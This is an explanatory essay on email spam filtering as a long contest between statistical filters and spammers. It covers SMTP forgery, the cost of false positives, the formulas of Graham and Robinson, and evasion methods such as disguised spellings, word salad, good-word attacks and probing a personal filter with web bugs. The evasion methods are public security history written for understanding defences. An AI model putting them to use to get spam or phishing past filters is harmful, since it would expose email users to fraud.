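# Email spam filtering as a contest between narrow AI and its adversaries

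## Spam, filters and the question this case raises

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or defraud the reader. A spam filter is a program that scores each incoming message and uses the score to decide whether to put it in the inbox, put it in a junk folder or refuse it. Since the late 1990s, spammers have studied these filters and changed their messages when a filter began to catch them. Few machine-learning systems have worked under deliberate attack for so long, and there is a long record of what the attackers tried and how the defenders responded.

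Spam is hard to define because whether a message counts as spam depends on who receives it. Brunton's *Spam* (2013), a history of junk messages, recounts how two researchers, Cormack and Lynam, tried to label the internal email of Enron, the Texas energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They defined spam as unsolicited, unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. They marked many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, but later suspected that they had been wrong, because such messages were ordinary office correspondence at Enron. A stock tip that would be spam if a stranger sent it could be normal mail from the company's chairman. In practice, large email providers count as spam whatever their users report as spam.

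### How a message travels, and what a sender can forge

Email is sent using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a set of rules first standardised in 1982. The sender delivers a message to a mail server, which forwards it to the recipient's mail server, and the recipient fetches it from there (Debatty, 2020, *Email (in)security*). The message may also pass through other servers, called relays, between the two.

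The 2008 edition of the standard, *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), includes a sample session between two such servers. A machine at bar.com connects to one at foo.com, gives its name, and then gives the addresses of the sender, Smith, and three recipients, one at a time. The receiving server accepts Jones and Brown but refuses Green, who has no mailbox there. The first machine waits for a reply to each command and sends the message itself only after these steps. Once the receiving server has accepted the message, it must either deliver it or report the failure.

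The addresses in those commands make up the envelope. The message inside has a header section (From, To, Subject and so on) and a body, and the header doesn't have to match the envelope. Klensin forbids servers from working out a message's final route from its headers.

A sender can write almost anything in an email, including its subject, date and body. According to Portland State University's course page *Email Security*, the From line is also just text the sender types, so anyone can claim to be the head of your company. Even the recorded route can be partly false. Each relay adds a "Received" line showing where it got the message, but a spammer can insert fake ones before the message reaches the first trustworthy relay.

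The connecting machine's IP address, its numerical address on the network, is harder to fake. The machine has to receive each reply before it can continue, and a false address would send the replies elsewhere and stall the session. Spammers have mostly got round this by sending from other people's machines, either through poorly secured relays or from a botnet, a set of hijacked computers that an attacker controls. The receiving server then sees a genuine address but can learn little from it about who really sent the message.

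Spammers also find it hard to do without a working link, but for a different reason. In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that did much to popularise statistical filters, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) argued that spammers could circumvent any other barrier but still had to deliver their message. If the link leads nowhere, nobody buys. Spammers can disguise the link, however. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, a regular test of commercial filters, Răileanu and Luca (2026) describe a message from August 2026 that posed as a notice from the Romanian bank BCR. It came from the unrelated domain xmasbrick.com, and its link gave the destination in hexadecimal digits instead of a name. The message also passed sender authentication, which verifies the domain a message came from but not whether the domain's owner is honest.

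### Why spam pays

In 2002, Graham put the response to spam at 15 replies per million messages at best, against 3,000 per million for a catalogue mailing. The spam figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. No business that paid for printing and postage could survive on that response rate, but the spammer pays practically nothing per message, and the recipients bear most of the burden. Graham reckoned that if a million people each spend one second deleting a message, they lose about five working weeks between them, though at forty hours a week the total is nearer seven.

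If each reply is worth $20 to the spammer, to take an invented figure, a million messages that all reach an inbox bring in $300, and he makes a profit if sending them costs less than that. If filters stop 99 of every 100, the same million brings in $3. He can make up the loss by sending a hundred times as many messages, which may still be cheap, or he can double his income by finding a wording that gets 2% through instead of 1%. If half of all spam were getting through, one extra percentage point would raise his income by only a fiftieth. A good filter therefore cuts what spammers earn but raises the relative reward for finding a small hole in it.

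Spammers have not given up, though Graham hoped that filters would eventually reduce responses enough to make them do so. Spam made up roughly 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, when a large service such as Microsoft's Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages in a day. The security company Kaspersky's annual report, *Spam and phishing in 2025*, puts that year's share at 44.99% of all email worldwide.

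These figures do not reliably show a clean rise and fall. The last one rests on a single vendor's telemetry, and Kaspersky (2026) explained in its press release that its "spam" can include scams, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or payment details) and malware. The earlier estimates come from other sources and used other methods. Spam's share of email can also fall while the number of spam messages rises, if legitimate mail grows faster. Spam still seems to be a mass business. *«Почта Mail» заблокировала 5 млрд спам-писем за три месяца* (VerKo, 2026) reports that the Russian service Mail blocked 5 billion spam messages in the third quarter of 2026, about 54 million a day, by the provider's own count.

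### Two kinds of error

A spam filter makes a false negative when it lets spam through and a false positive when it treats a legitimate message as spam. For most people, a false positive is much worse. A false negative wastes a second and causes some irritation, but a false positive may make someone miss a job offer or a hospital appointment, perhaps without ever finding out. Graham judged false positives "an order of magnitude worse" and added that the danger grows as filters improve, because people who trust their filter stop looking through the junk folder.

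Most filters score each message and compare the score with a threshold. Graham's filter computed the probability that a message was spam and treated it as spam if the result was above 0.9. Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate messages (false positives) but lets more spam through (false negatives). The table uses invented counts for 1,000 messages, 450 spam and 550 legitimate. Its last column counts one false positive as ten false negatives, in line with Graham's judgement.

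| Threshold | Spam caught | False negatives | False positives | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 445 | 5 | 11 | 115 |
| 0.90 | 435 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 390 | 60 | 1 | 70 |

The lowest threshold produces the fewest errors, 16 compared with 18 and 61 for the other two. But if blocking one legitimate email counts as much as letting through ten spam messages, the middle threshold is clearly better. A sensible operator accepts that it lets through three times as much spam as the lowest.

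Because the operator has to give doubtful mail the benefit of the doubt, spammers have an advantage that doesn't depend on cleverness. They only need to make a message look doubtful, not innocent. Graham remarked that the exact threshold hardly mattered for his own mail because few messages scored near the middle, but that is true only while nobody is tuning messages to score there.

The same asymmetry is a reason to distrust any single figure for a filter's "accuracy". A program that blocked everything would catch all spam, so Răileanu and Luca report the catch rate and the false positive rate separately. In their test of September 2026, one product, Bitdefender GravityZone Premium, caught 99.994% of the spam with a false positive rate of 0.00%. It missed 0.03% of phishing messages, about five times its miss rate for spam in general. These numbers are impressive, but half of the products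 in the test took part on condition that their results stayed private, so the published scores may make filters in general look better than they are. Also, at a service that receives a billion spam messages a day, a miss rate of 0.006% would still let 60,000 of them through.

### Where the adaptation happens

Graham observed that a person hired to throw out your spam would have little trouble, and he asked how much of that work a program could do "short of AI". Such a person could also cope with a trick that nobody had tried before. Spammers have always had this ability, but for most of their history filters have had nothing comparable. How did the defenders keep email usable despite this disadvantage?

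Narrow AI means a system that people build and train for one bounded task, and a spam filter is a clear example. When spammers find a new trick, the response can come from two quite different places.

One is general reasoning in the filter, where the deployed filter works out the unfamiliar trick while reading the message, without new labels, rules or weights. Suppose a filter has no example of a message like the false notice from the Romanian bank, no rule against it and no record of the domain. It would be using general reasoning if it still blocked the notice because a bank is unlikely to write to its customers from xmasbrick.com or hide its web address in a row of digits.

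The other is adaptation outside the filter. The deployed filter stays a simple classifier, and the change comes from retraining on newly labelled messages, from updated data about the reputation of senders and links, or from people. Suppose that spammers start to write "fr3e" for "free". A filter that counts words has no weight for the new spelling, so the messages get through. Users report them, and a separate program uses the reports to recalculate the weights overnight. By morning the filter is still doing the same arithmetic, but with the new weights "fr3e" counts heavily against any message that contains it.

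Some systems are hard to classify. One example is a filter that looks up a message's links in a database of recent complaints, then uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read the message with fixed weights. If the filter stops a new fraud, the cause might be the model's reading or the complaints people made an hour earlier. One way to find out is to restore the database, and everything else that gets updated, to its state on the day before the fraud first appeared, and then run the filter again.

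Catching a newly disguised message can be misleading evidence of general reasoning. A word-counting filter that is no longer updated may well stop the first "fr3e" message it receives simply because the rest of the message resembles last week's spam. This does not count as general reasoning, because the filter has not worked out that "fr3e" means "free". Telling the two apart requires knowing which parts of the message the decision depended on, and published catch rates rarely include that.

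There are five main explanations of how defenders kept up, and a person can hold several of them at once:

1. Filters became better at reading the message, drawing more evidence from its words, headers and pictures and weighing that evidence more accurately.
2. Operators retrained their filters on fresh labels so quickly that a successful trick did not stay successful for long.
3. Providers came to judge senders, addresses and links by their past record, so that disguising the text gained a spammer less.
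4. People did much of the work: analysts found the new tricks, abuse teams closed accounts, and courts and police went after the senders.
5. Filters themselves, most recently those built on language models, acquired enough general reasoning to see through tricks they had not met before.

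## The case for reading the message: from written rules to learned classifiers

Graham thought a filter could beat spammers just by reading their messages, because they can't avoid delivering them. In his survey of the field, *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack (2008) similarly noted that spam has to carry a "payload" that benefits the sender, such as a product name, a link or a phone number. This payload may help a filter identify the spam.

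### Rules written by hand

The crudest content filter looks for a single word. Graham found that the word "click" would catch 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. That is a lot of spam to catch with one line of code, but someone who gets 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four of them a week.

Longer word lists had the same problem. *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, a 2003 trade press article in MCPmag, gave two reasons why keyword filters disappointed people. Suspicious words also appear in wanted mail (a journalist needs press releases, which look a lot like spam), and spammers soon learned to write "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

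A pattern that matches many spellings at once deals with some of this, but it can also catch legitimate mail. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, recalled from his years on Gmail's abuse team that one such pattern accidentally made mail vanish for an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, whose name contains "viagra" when the space is removed. Gmail used such patterns only as a last resort.

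A more forgiving design combines many weak rules. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that began as a rewrite of a script from 1997 and 1998, gives points for each suspicious feature and compares the total with a threshold. In an invented example, a subject line in capitals adds 2 points, an offer to remove you from a list adds 2, and a sign that the message answers one of yours subtracts 3. A friend's reply with a subject line in capitals then scores −1, while a stranger's message with both suspicious features scores 4. The description of an early filter on the Fluidinfo site gives a similar example, in which a removal notice and rows of exclamation marks count for less if they appear inside an included message, because somebody is probably just forwarding spam.

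Scoring made rules much more usable, and the first release of Gmail ran SpamAssassin, though Google soon replaced it with its own filter. But someone had to decide how many points a feature such as capitals deserved, and Graham complained that nobody, including the developer, knew what a score meant. He had spent about six months writing rules himself and found that the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and that stricter rules blocked more of his legitimate mail. He still thought that such filters were right in many details, but that they lacked a disciplined way to combine the evidence.

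### The first learned filters

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, proposed to get that discipline from probability theory. They objected that hand-built rules needed constant tuning by users who might not be good at it, and that most rules gave a flat yes or no. Their filter learned from messages that people had already sorted. It treated each message as a list of features that were either present or absent, and applied Bayes' theorem:

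P(junk | features) = P(features | junk) × P(junk) / P(features)

The difficult term is P(features | junk), the chance that a junk message has exactly this combination of features. Nobody can estimate it by counting, because almost no combination occurs twice. Sahami and colleagues therefore made the "naive" assumption that features occur independently of one another within junk messages and within legitimate ones. The chance of the combination is then the product of the chances of its individual features, which are easy to estimate by counting.

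The filter used the 500 features that revealed most about whether a message was junk. The candidates included single words, about 35 phrases (such as "FREE!" and "be over 21"), and about 20 other clues, such as the hour of arrival and whether the sender's address ended in .edu. The filter blocked a message only if it calculated a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk.

The researchers trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk and wrongly blocked 6.6% of the legitimate mail. With all the features, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. Most of the gain came from the 20 extra clues, which the researchers had mostly thought up in a short meeting. Even this learned filter therefore relied a good deal on people's knowledge of what junk mail looked like.

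The filter did less well in a live trial, in which a single user received 222 messages over one week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was from somebody who had forwarded junk mail under the words "Check out this spam...". Sahami and colleagues found the three mistakes harmless and judged the system practical for commercial use.

Pantel and Lin presented another Bayesian filter at the same conference. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) reported that it caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. This was not a great advance on simply searching for the word "click", which caught 79.7% of Graham's spam at about the same false positive rate, though the two figures come from different people's mail. Graham attributed the weak result partly to the tiny training set (160 spam messages and 466 others) and even more to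 the decision to ignore the headers.

### Graham's formula

Graham's own filter started from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It split all of them, including headers and HTML code, into tokens, and counted how often each token occurred in spam (b) and in legitimate mail (g). The token's spam probability was then

p = (b / spam messages) / (b / spam messages + 2g / legitimate messages)

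with each of the two fractions capped at 1. The 2 is there to prevent false positives. Take a word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 20 times in the legitimate mail. Plain counting would give it a probability of .91, but doubling the legitimate count brings that down to .83.

Graham found the other settings by trial and error:

- No probability could go below .01 or above .99. Without these limits, a word that had never appeared in legitimate mail would get a probability of 1, and it would condemn a message whatever else the message contained.
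- A word that the filter had never seen got .4, slightly on the innocent side, because the vocabulary of spam tends to be "all too familiar".
- Only the fifteen tokens furthest from .5 counted towards the verdict. Otherwise a long message could bury its sales pitch in harmless text.

The filter multiplied the fifteen probabilities together, did the same with their complements, and combined the results:

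P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

This version of Bayes' theorem assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. Graham made this assumption because the actual proportion of spam in his inbox changed from hour to hour.

For most spam, all fifteen tokens in the calculation had a probability of .99, but Graham also gave an unusual example with mixed evidence. The calculation is easiest to follow as odds. A token with probability p multiplies the odds of spam by p / (1 − p), so a probability of .99 multiplies them by 99, and a probability below .5 lowers them.

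| Token | Spam probability | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | .99 | × 99 |
| promotion | .99 | × 99 |
| republic | .99 | × 99 |
| enter | .9075 | × 9.81 |
| quality | .8921 | × 8.27 |
| investment | .8568 | × 5.98 |
| valuable | .8235 | × 4.67 |
| very | .1476 | ÷ 5.78 |
| organization | .1245 | ÷ 7.03 |
| supported | .0902 | ÷ 10.1 |
| people's | .0902 | ÷ 10.1 |
| sorry | .0822 | ÷ 11.2 |
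| standardization | .0735 | ÷ 12.6 |
| mandatory | .0472 | ÷ 20.2 |
| shortest | .0472 | ÷ 20.2 |

The odds start at 1 to 1. The seven tokens that suggest spam multiply them by about 2.2 billion, and the eight that suggest legitimate mail divide them by about 237 million. The result is odds of roughly 9.3 to 1, or a probability of .9027. The threshold was .9, so the filter barely caught the message.

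Some of these numbers are accidents. "Republic" scored high mainly because it was common in Nigerian scam letters, and "enter" because it appeared in instructions for unsubscribing, although it wasn't used that way in this message. Graham noticed that such accidents tended to move the score in the right direction, and that the method could tolerate quite a few misses. But the method was more sensitive to his settings than that suggests. If he had capped probabilities at .98 instead of .99, the same message would have scored .53 and reached his inbox.

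### When words come in groups

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the tokens are independent. In Graham's mail, for example, "sex" had a spam probability of .97 and "sexy" .99, and he calculated that a message with both words and no other evidence was 99.97% certain to be spam. But a message with one of those words is much more likely to contain the other, so the formula gives the second word too much weight.

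SpamBayes, an open-source filter that began with Graham's formula, had the same problem with HTML. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, tokens such as "font", "table" and the code for bright red tended to appear together, and the filter counted each as separate evidence of spam, which penalized legitimate messages with formatting. The project got its best results by discarding most of those clues. Graham's scoring also made the worst kind of error, giving some legitimate messages scores close to certain spam.

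In a mailing-list discussion with Robinson and Louis (2002), the SpamBayes developer Tim Peters drew 50 random "word probabilities" between 0 and 1, combined them, and repeated this 5,000 times. Although the numbers contained no evidence, Graham's formula gave a score below .05 or above .95 in 4,132 cases. An alternative from Gary Robinson, who ran a company specialising in online trust and reputation, always gave a score between .35 and .65. But it responded too weakly to strong evidence. When Peters added 50 tokens, each with a spam probability of .99, its average score rose only to .70.

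Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, set out a better repair, which has two parts. The first deals with rare words. A word that has appeared in one message, which happened to be spam, has a raw probability of 1, and nobody should believe that. Robinson mixed the raw figure p(w) with a prior guess x:

f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of messages that contained the word and s is the weight of the prior guess. With his suggested starting values, s = 1 and x = .5, a word seen in only one message, a spam, gets .75. A word seen in ten messages, all spam, gets .95.

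The second part replaces Graham's way of combining the words with a method from the statistician R. A. Fisher. Multiply the f(w) values together, and ask how often a product this small would turn up if the values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Call the answer H. If H is close to zero, the message has more innocent words than chance would explain. Doing the same with 1 − f(w) gives S, which is close to zero when there are too many spam words. The final indicator is

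I = (1 + H − S) / 2

which is near 1 for spam and near 0 for legitimate mail. If the message has strong evidence both ways, H and S are both tiny and I comes out near .5.

Graham's borderline message is a case of this. On the same fifteen probabilities, H is about .083 and S about .033, so I is about .52. Graham's formula gave the message a 90% probability of being spam, whereas Robinson's would have left it undecided. The message was spam, so Robinson's change would have made the user take a moment to check it. The change helps with messages like the forwarded junk mail that Sahami and colleagues' filter misfiled, which Robinson also used as an example of strong evidence on both sides. Peters (2003) said in *How low can you go?* that the new method turned the old "spectacular failures" into solid "unsures", and SpamBayes showed such messages to the user as a separate category.

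Robinson reported that, in tests on large numbers of messages, his method agreed with human judgement better than naive Bayesian methods did, but he did not know whether its handling of dependent words was the reason. He also accepted that Graham's version worked surprisingly well. In *chi-square* (Robinson, 2002), he agreed with a correspondent that a handful of strongly indicative words is usually enough to classify a message.

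Neither formula can correct misleading counts. Greg Louis, who tested Robinson's ideas in another filter, found a harmless message that had scored about .93 partly because it mentioned "fetchmail-5.9.14". He had added a lot of spam to the training data since that version of the mail program came out, so its name had become a sign of spam. Several SpamBayes users trained on new spam and old legitimate mail, so their filters learned to treat a 2001 date as a sign of legitimate mail.

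### Weights learned together, and filters without words

Naive Bayes calculates each token's weight from that token's own counts, whereas logistic regression sets all the weights together. The filter adds up the weights of the tokens in a message and converts the total t into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). During training, a program repeatedly compares these probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

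The difference matters most when tokens tend to appear together. For example, "font", "table" and the code for red might always appear together, in messages that are spam nine times out of ten. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 9 for each token and gets 729 to 1. Logistic regression can divide the weight among the three tokens so that together they give the correct 9 to 1. A support vector machine also learns its weights jointly, but its training maximizes the gap between spam and legitimate messages.

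Microsoft used methods of this family for Hotmail, and by 2007 they could halve the amount of spam that got past a naive Bayes filter. Scott Yih of Microsoft Research found that training one filter to identify the difficult messages and a second on those alone could cut the remaining spam by 20% or more.

A filter that looks up whole words has no weight for a new spelling, however good its other weights are. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) cited a count of 1,300,925,111,156,286,160,896 legible ways to write "viagra". It proposed treating a message as a string of characters instead of a collection of words, using methods that compress computer files.

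A compression program of this type predicts each character from the ones before it, and the better its predictions, the less space the text takes up. Bratko's approach builds one model from spam and another from legitimate mail, then compresses each new message with both. If the spam model compresses the message more, it is probably spam. A word filter treats "mortgagge" as an unknown token, but a model trained on many spam messages about mortgages will predict most of its letters correctly, so the extra "g" adds little to the compressed size.

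Filtering by data compression did well in the first large public comparison of spam filters, the TREC 2005 spam track. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reported tests of 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages, and singled out compression as particularly worthy of further work. Compression beat established machine-learning methods, although nobody fully understood why. *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (Bratko, Cormack and colleagues, 2006) argued that because spam keeps changing, filters need to be able to learn quickly and robustly from one message at a time.

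TREC provides some of the clearest evidence that better reading matters. The filters were tested on the same messages, so the differences in their results came from how they processed and learned from the mail. However, the spam had been collected beforehand, so its senders couldn't respond to the filters being tested. Compression models also had practical drawbacks, and few working filters adopted them. They used a lot of memory and could contain pieces of the private email they were trained on, which is a serious problem for a company that wants to build one filter from many people's mail.

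### How good were Graham's results?

In August 2002 Graham claimed that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages per 1,000, with no false positives. He later explained that he had tested for false positives on about 4,000 legitimate messages. Zero errors in a sample of that size is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly one in 1,300.

By January 2003 he had made his tokens more specific by distinguishing capitals from small letters, keeping exclamation marks, and recording whether a word came from the subject line, an address or a link. Previously every form of "free" had a spam probability of .76. Now "FREE" in a subject line had a probability of .9999, and a plain "free" in the body had .65. The filter went from recognising about 23,000 tokens to 187,000.

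Over a month, the new filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages, a catch rate of 99.75%. It also produced Graham's first false positives, and he soon counted five among roughly 7,740 legitimate messages, or .06%. One was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The earlier filter ignored capitalization and would have delivered it, so the error came directly from the new filter's closer analysis of the text. Graham did not trust the .06% figure and treated the five errors as bugs to fix.

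All of these results come from one man's mail, which was unusually easy to tell from spam. He wrote about programming, so the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was a strong sign that a message was legitimate. He didn't regard this as a flaw in the test, because he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail. But his figures don't measure how well a single filter would work for millions of different people. They also predate any serious effort by spammers to fool statistical filters, as he noted himself.

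### If the spammers know how it works

Graham proposed a harder test for any plan against spam, which was how well spammers could get past it if they knew exactly how it worked. He thought his own plan would pass. Avoiding a few bad words would not help spammers, because the filter weighed everything in the message, including the headers. They would have to make their mail look just like the recipient's ordinary mail, which would make selling things difficult.

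Personal filters would be harder still to evade. When everyone shares one fixed filter, a spammer can run his own copy and adjust a message until it passes. By 2003 a company called Assurance Systems was offering to run customers' mail through SpamAssassin and tell them whether it would be caught. If every recipient's filter held different probabilities, the spammer would have to send a test mailing for every change.

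This is a good argument about advertising, but two things weaken it. First, Graham's own essay describes a spam message that got past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris", words that were common in his mail, even though it also talked about prices and guarantees. Spam can therefore get through without looking just like ordinary mail, and a spammer who could guess such words might add them on purpose. Second, an advertiser loses customers when he has to sound like ordinary correspondence, but a fraudster who poses as a bank or a colleague relies on sounding ordinary. Cormack gave the example of a fake Microsoft security update, which some recipients will believe is real.

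Graham also predicted that once filters had blocked the sales talk, spam would consist of a line or two of neutral text, such as "Thought you should check out the following", and a link. One of the four messages that got through in his month of testing was of this type. The sender claimed to have finally finished a homepage and asked Graham to have a look, but the page advertised a pornographic site.

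Graham admitted that a filter has nothing to detect in such a message if the headers are clean and the link is new. He hoped that so few people would respond to it that sending it wouldn't pay. If they did respond, he told ;login: (2004), a magazine for system administrators, the filter could follow the link and read the page. He was less confident about filtering email from the Bulgarian companies that kept offering him contract programming. Their messages used the same words as his real mail, and he expected their websites would too. He suggested that the only way to catch those messages might be a central list of the domains that spam advertises.

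## How spammers evaded text filters: disguised words and word salad

Spammers have attacked every step of a text filter's work, from splitting a message into tokens to learning from newly labelled mail. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways to get past a Bayesian filter, using fewer bad tokens or adding more good ones, and reported that spammers were trying both. A more ambitious attacker can also try to corrupt the filter's training.

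### Disguised words

The easiest way to use fewer bad tokens is to disguise them from the filter. A spammer can misspell a word or space it out, and the filter may then read "V i a g r a" as six separate letters. HTML, the markup language of web pages and much email, lets spammers disguise words without the reader noticing. They can put an invisible comment inside a word, so that "free" becomes `fr<!-- x -->ee`, or replace a letter with its numeric code, as in `fr&#101;e`. The reader sees "free" in both cases. A filter could undo these tricks by working out what the reader would see, but in the mid-2000s this took too much computing for a busy mail server.

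In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail contained letters written as codes. These are easy to detect because legitimate mail hardly ever contains codes for ordinary letters such as "e". Spammers gave up the trick soon after Hotmail and others began to look for it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of Hotmail's spam that used comments or other tags to break up words rose from 7% to 15%. Some of the many ways to break up a word are hard to detect, and spammers were evidently watching which tricks still worked.

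Some filters were not vulnerable to these tricks. Graham's 2002 filter already ignored HTML comments instead of treating them as gaps between words, so it would still have read "free" when a comment split the word.

Disguising a single word also does little to get typical spam past the filter. Graham's typical spam had more than fifteen tokens with a spam probability of .99, and his filter used only fifteen of them. If the spammer disguised one, the filter used another and the score stayed the same. Disguise helps only when a message contains little other evidence of spam, as in the borderline message that scored .9027. If the spammer had disguised the word "madam", that message would have scored at most about .30 and reached the inbox.

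### Why a disguise backfires once the filter has learned it

In Graham's filter, a disguised word could be stronger evidence of spam than the plain one. "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848, which multiplied the odds of spam by about 65, while "V1agra" had a probability of .9998, which multiplied them by about 5,000. Some legitimate messages mention Viagra, but hardly anyone except a spammer writes it with a 1. Graham noted that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his own mail was about spam. Broken words were also evidence of spam, because ordinary mail doesn't contain stray pieces of words. A lone "S" in a subject line had a probability of .9427. So were the random names that spammers put in the From line, since Graham had never had a legitimate message from a stranger called Krystal or Louella.

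A spammer therefore has to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in his message. The columnist Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), doubted the count of more than a sextillion spellings because most would be unreadable, but he thought at least a million were usable. In principle, a simple program could give every recipient a different spelling.

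Spammers seem to have made little use of the many possible ways to disguise the word "Viagra". Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of the word, then searched for them in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. The ordinary spellings were by far the most common. "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. A few odd forms, such as "VtAGGjRA", appeared only once, all within a few days of June 2006, and may have come from a program that generated spellings at random.

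Hayes found this puzzling, because spammers should have disguised the word every time if they needed to, and otherwise had no reason to bother. Perhaps some were writing to people with no filter, or never checked their results. The spammers who adapted to Hotmail clearly did check, but getting past Hotmail's filter was worth much more to them than reaching one columnist. Hayes's own filter sent nearly all of these messages to the junk folder, however they spelled the word.

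Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed in avoiding bad tokens only if they rewrote their messages in innocent language. This was hard for someone selling mortgages, because "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage" all had high spam probabilities and other spammers would already have used the obvious substitutes. Software could misspell words, but Graham wrote in 2003 that rewriting the message "would take AI", and language models can now do it.

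### Random text against systems that match known spam

Many spam messages of the 2000s ended in a string of unrelated words or a passage from a novel. This word salad looks like an attempt to manipulate the filter's score, but it also has a simpler purpose.

Besides using learned filters, providers compare each new message with known spam, such as mail sent to trap accounts that should receive no legitimate messages. One fast method is to compute a checksum, a short number derived from the text, and block any message whose checksum matches that of known spam. Spammers can evade this check by adding a different random word to each copy, which gives each copy a different checksum. Gibberish works as well as innocent-looking words. Graham predicted in 2002 that spammers would respond to checksums by assembling their messages from interchangeable parts. More tolerant systems compute several checksums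 for each message, so that a small change doesn't hide its resemblance to known spam.

Random text is much less effective against a Bayesian filter. Graham explained that most randomly chosen words had never appeared in his mail, so they were too neutral to count among the fifteen strongest tokens. Although passages from books and news articles didn't look like spam, they had little in common with his legitimate mail.

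Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, said that filters could often still identify spam containing random words by its links and headers. The message discussed in the post, which hid its extra text in almost white letters, was an exception. Developers had considered making the filter ignore such text, but most of the proposals had not increased the amount of spam caught.

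Matching filters and learned filters work well together. If a spammer finds a wording that gets past a learned filter and sends it unchanged to a hundred million people, a matching filter will soon recognise it, so he has to vary every copy without raising its spam score.

### Words that lower the score

A good-word attack adds words that the filter has learned to associate with legitimate mail. Only fifteen tokens count toward the score of Graham's borderline message, so adding one word with a spam probability of .01 pushes out the weakest of them, "valuable" at .8235. Replacing a token that multiplied the odds of spam by 4.67 with one that divides them by 99 lowers the odds from 9.3 to 1 to about 1 to 50, and the score from .90 to about .02.

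One added word can reverse Graham's verdict, but Robinson's formula is much steadier. On the same fifteen tokens, the new word moves Robinson's score only from about .52 to .47, so the message would stay in the "unsure" category.

Typical spam is harder to get past the filter. If all fifteen tokens have a spam probability of .99 and the spammer replaces seven of them with words at .01, the score is still .99 because the bad tokens outnumber the good ones by one. Replacing an eighth lowers the score to .01.

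Those eight words also have to be among the tokens the filter uses. Probabilities of .01 and .99 are equally far from .5, and when Graham's filter had too many tokens at the extremes, it used the ones that came first. The good words must therefore come early in the message, before most of the sales talk. If the headers, which come first, already contain eight tokens at .99, adding words to the body can't help. John Graham-Cumming, who developed the open-source Bayesian filter POPFile, listed the trick of putting random words before the HTML as "Invisible Ink" in a talk (Graham-Cumming, 2003).

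SpamBayes recorded only whether a token appeared in a message, but POPFile counted every repetition. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that spammers could exploit POPFile's counting of repetitions to get their messages delivered.

### Guessing another person's good words

The words that got spam past Graham's filter, such as "perl" and "python", would have been neutral for most people. To beat a personal filter, a spammer would have to guess the names of your friends or the terms you use at work.

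*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes how Graham-Cumming tested this defence on his own filter in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message and sent copies without tracking which ones arrived. Only 0.04% got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message, to learn which copies had arrived. He used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

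This weakness was real but impractical to exploit, because attacking a million people this way would take ten billion test messages. A mail program can also prevent the attack by not loading remote images.

Spammers may have an easier way to find the words. *spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) is a reply to the programmer Skip Montanaro, who had suggested taking them from the target's web pages and public mailing-list posts. Spammers already collected addresses from such pages, so their software could save a few unusual words along with each address. This weakens Graham's argument considerably for people who write a lot in public, but matters less for everyone else.

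A filter shared by millions of people has no such protection, and spammers could test messages against Hotmail's simply by opening accounts there.

### Tests of word salad on working filters

In 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, with a very short advertisement for a program that removes spyware. They chose 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages as training data. Then they added between 10 and 400 words to the advertisement, making 1,000 versions at each length. In one series the words came from a dictionary, and in the other from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. SpamBayes classified them as follows:

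| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

After Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original advertisement and repeated the test, it still accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words added. But CRM114 blocked every message in both series, and common words raised the spam scores it assigned. Wittel and Wu suspected that some of the words had formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam, since it classifies messages by groups of words as well as single words.

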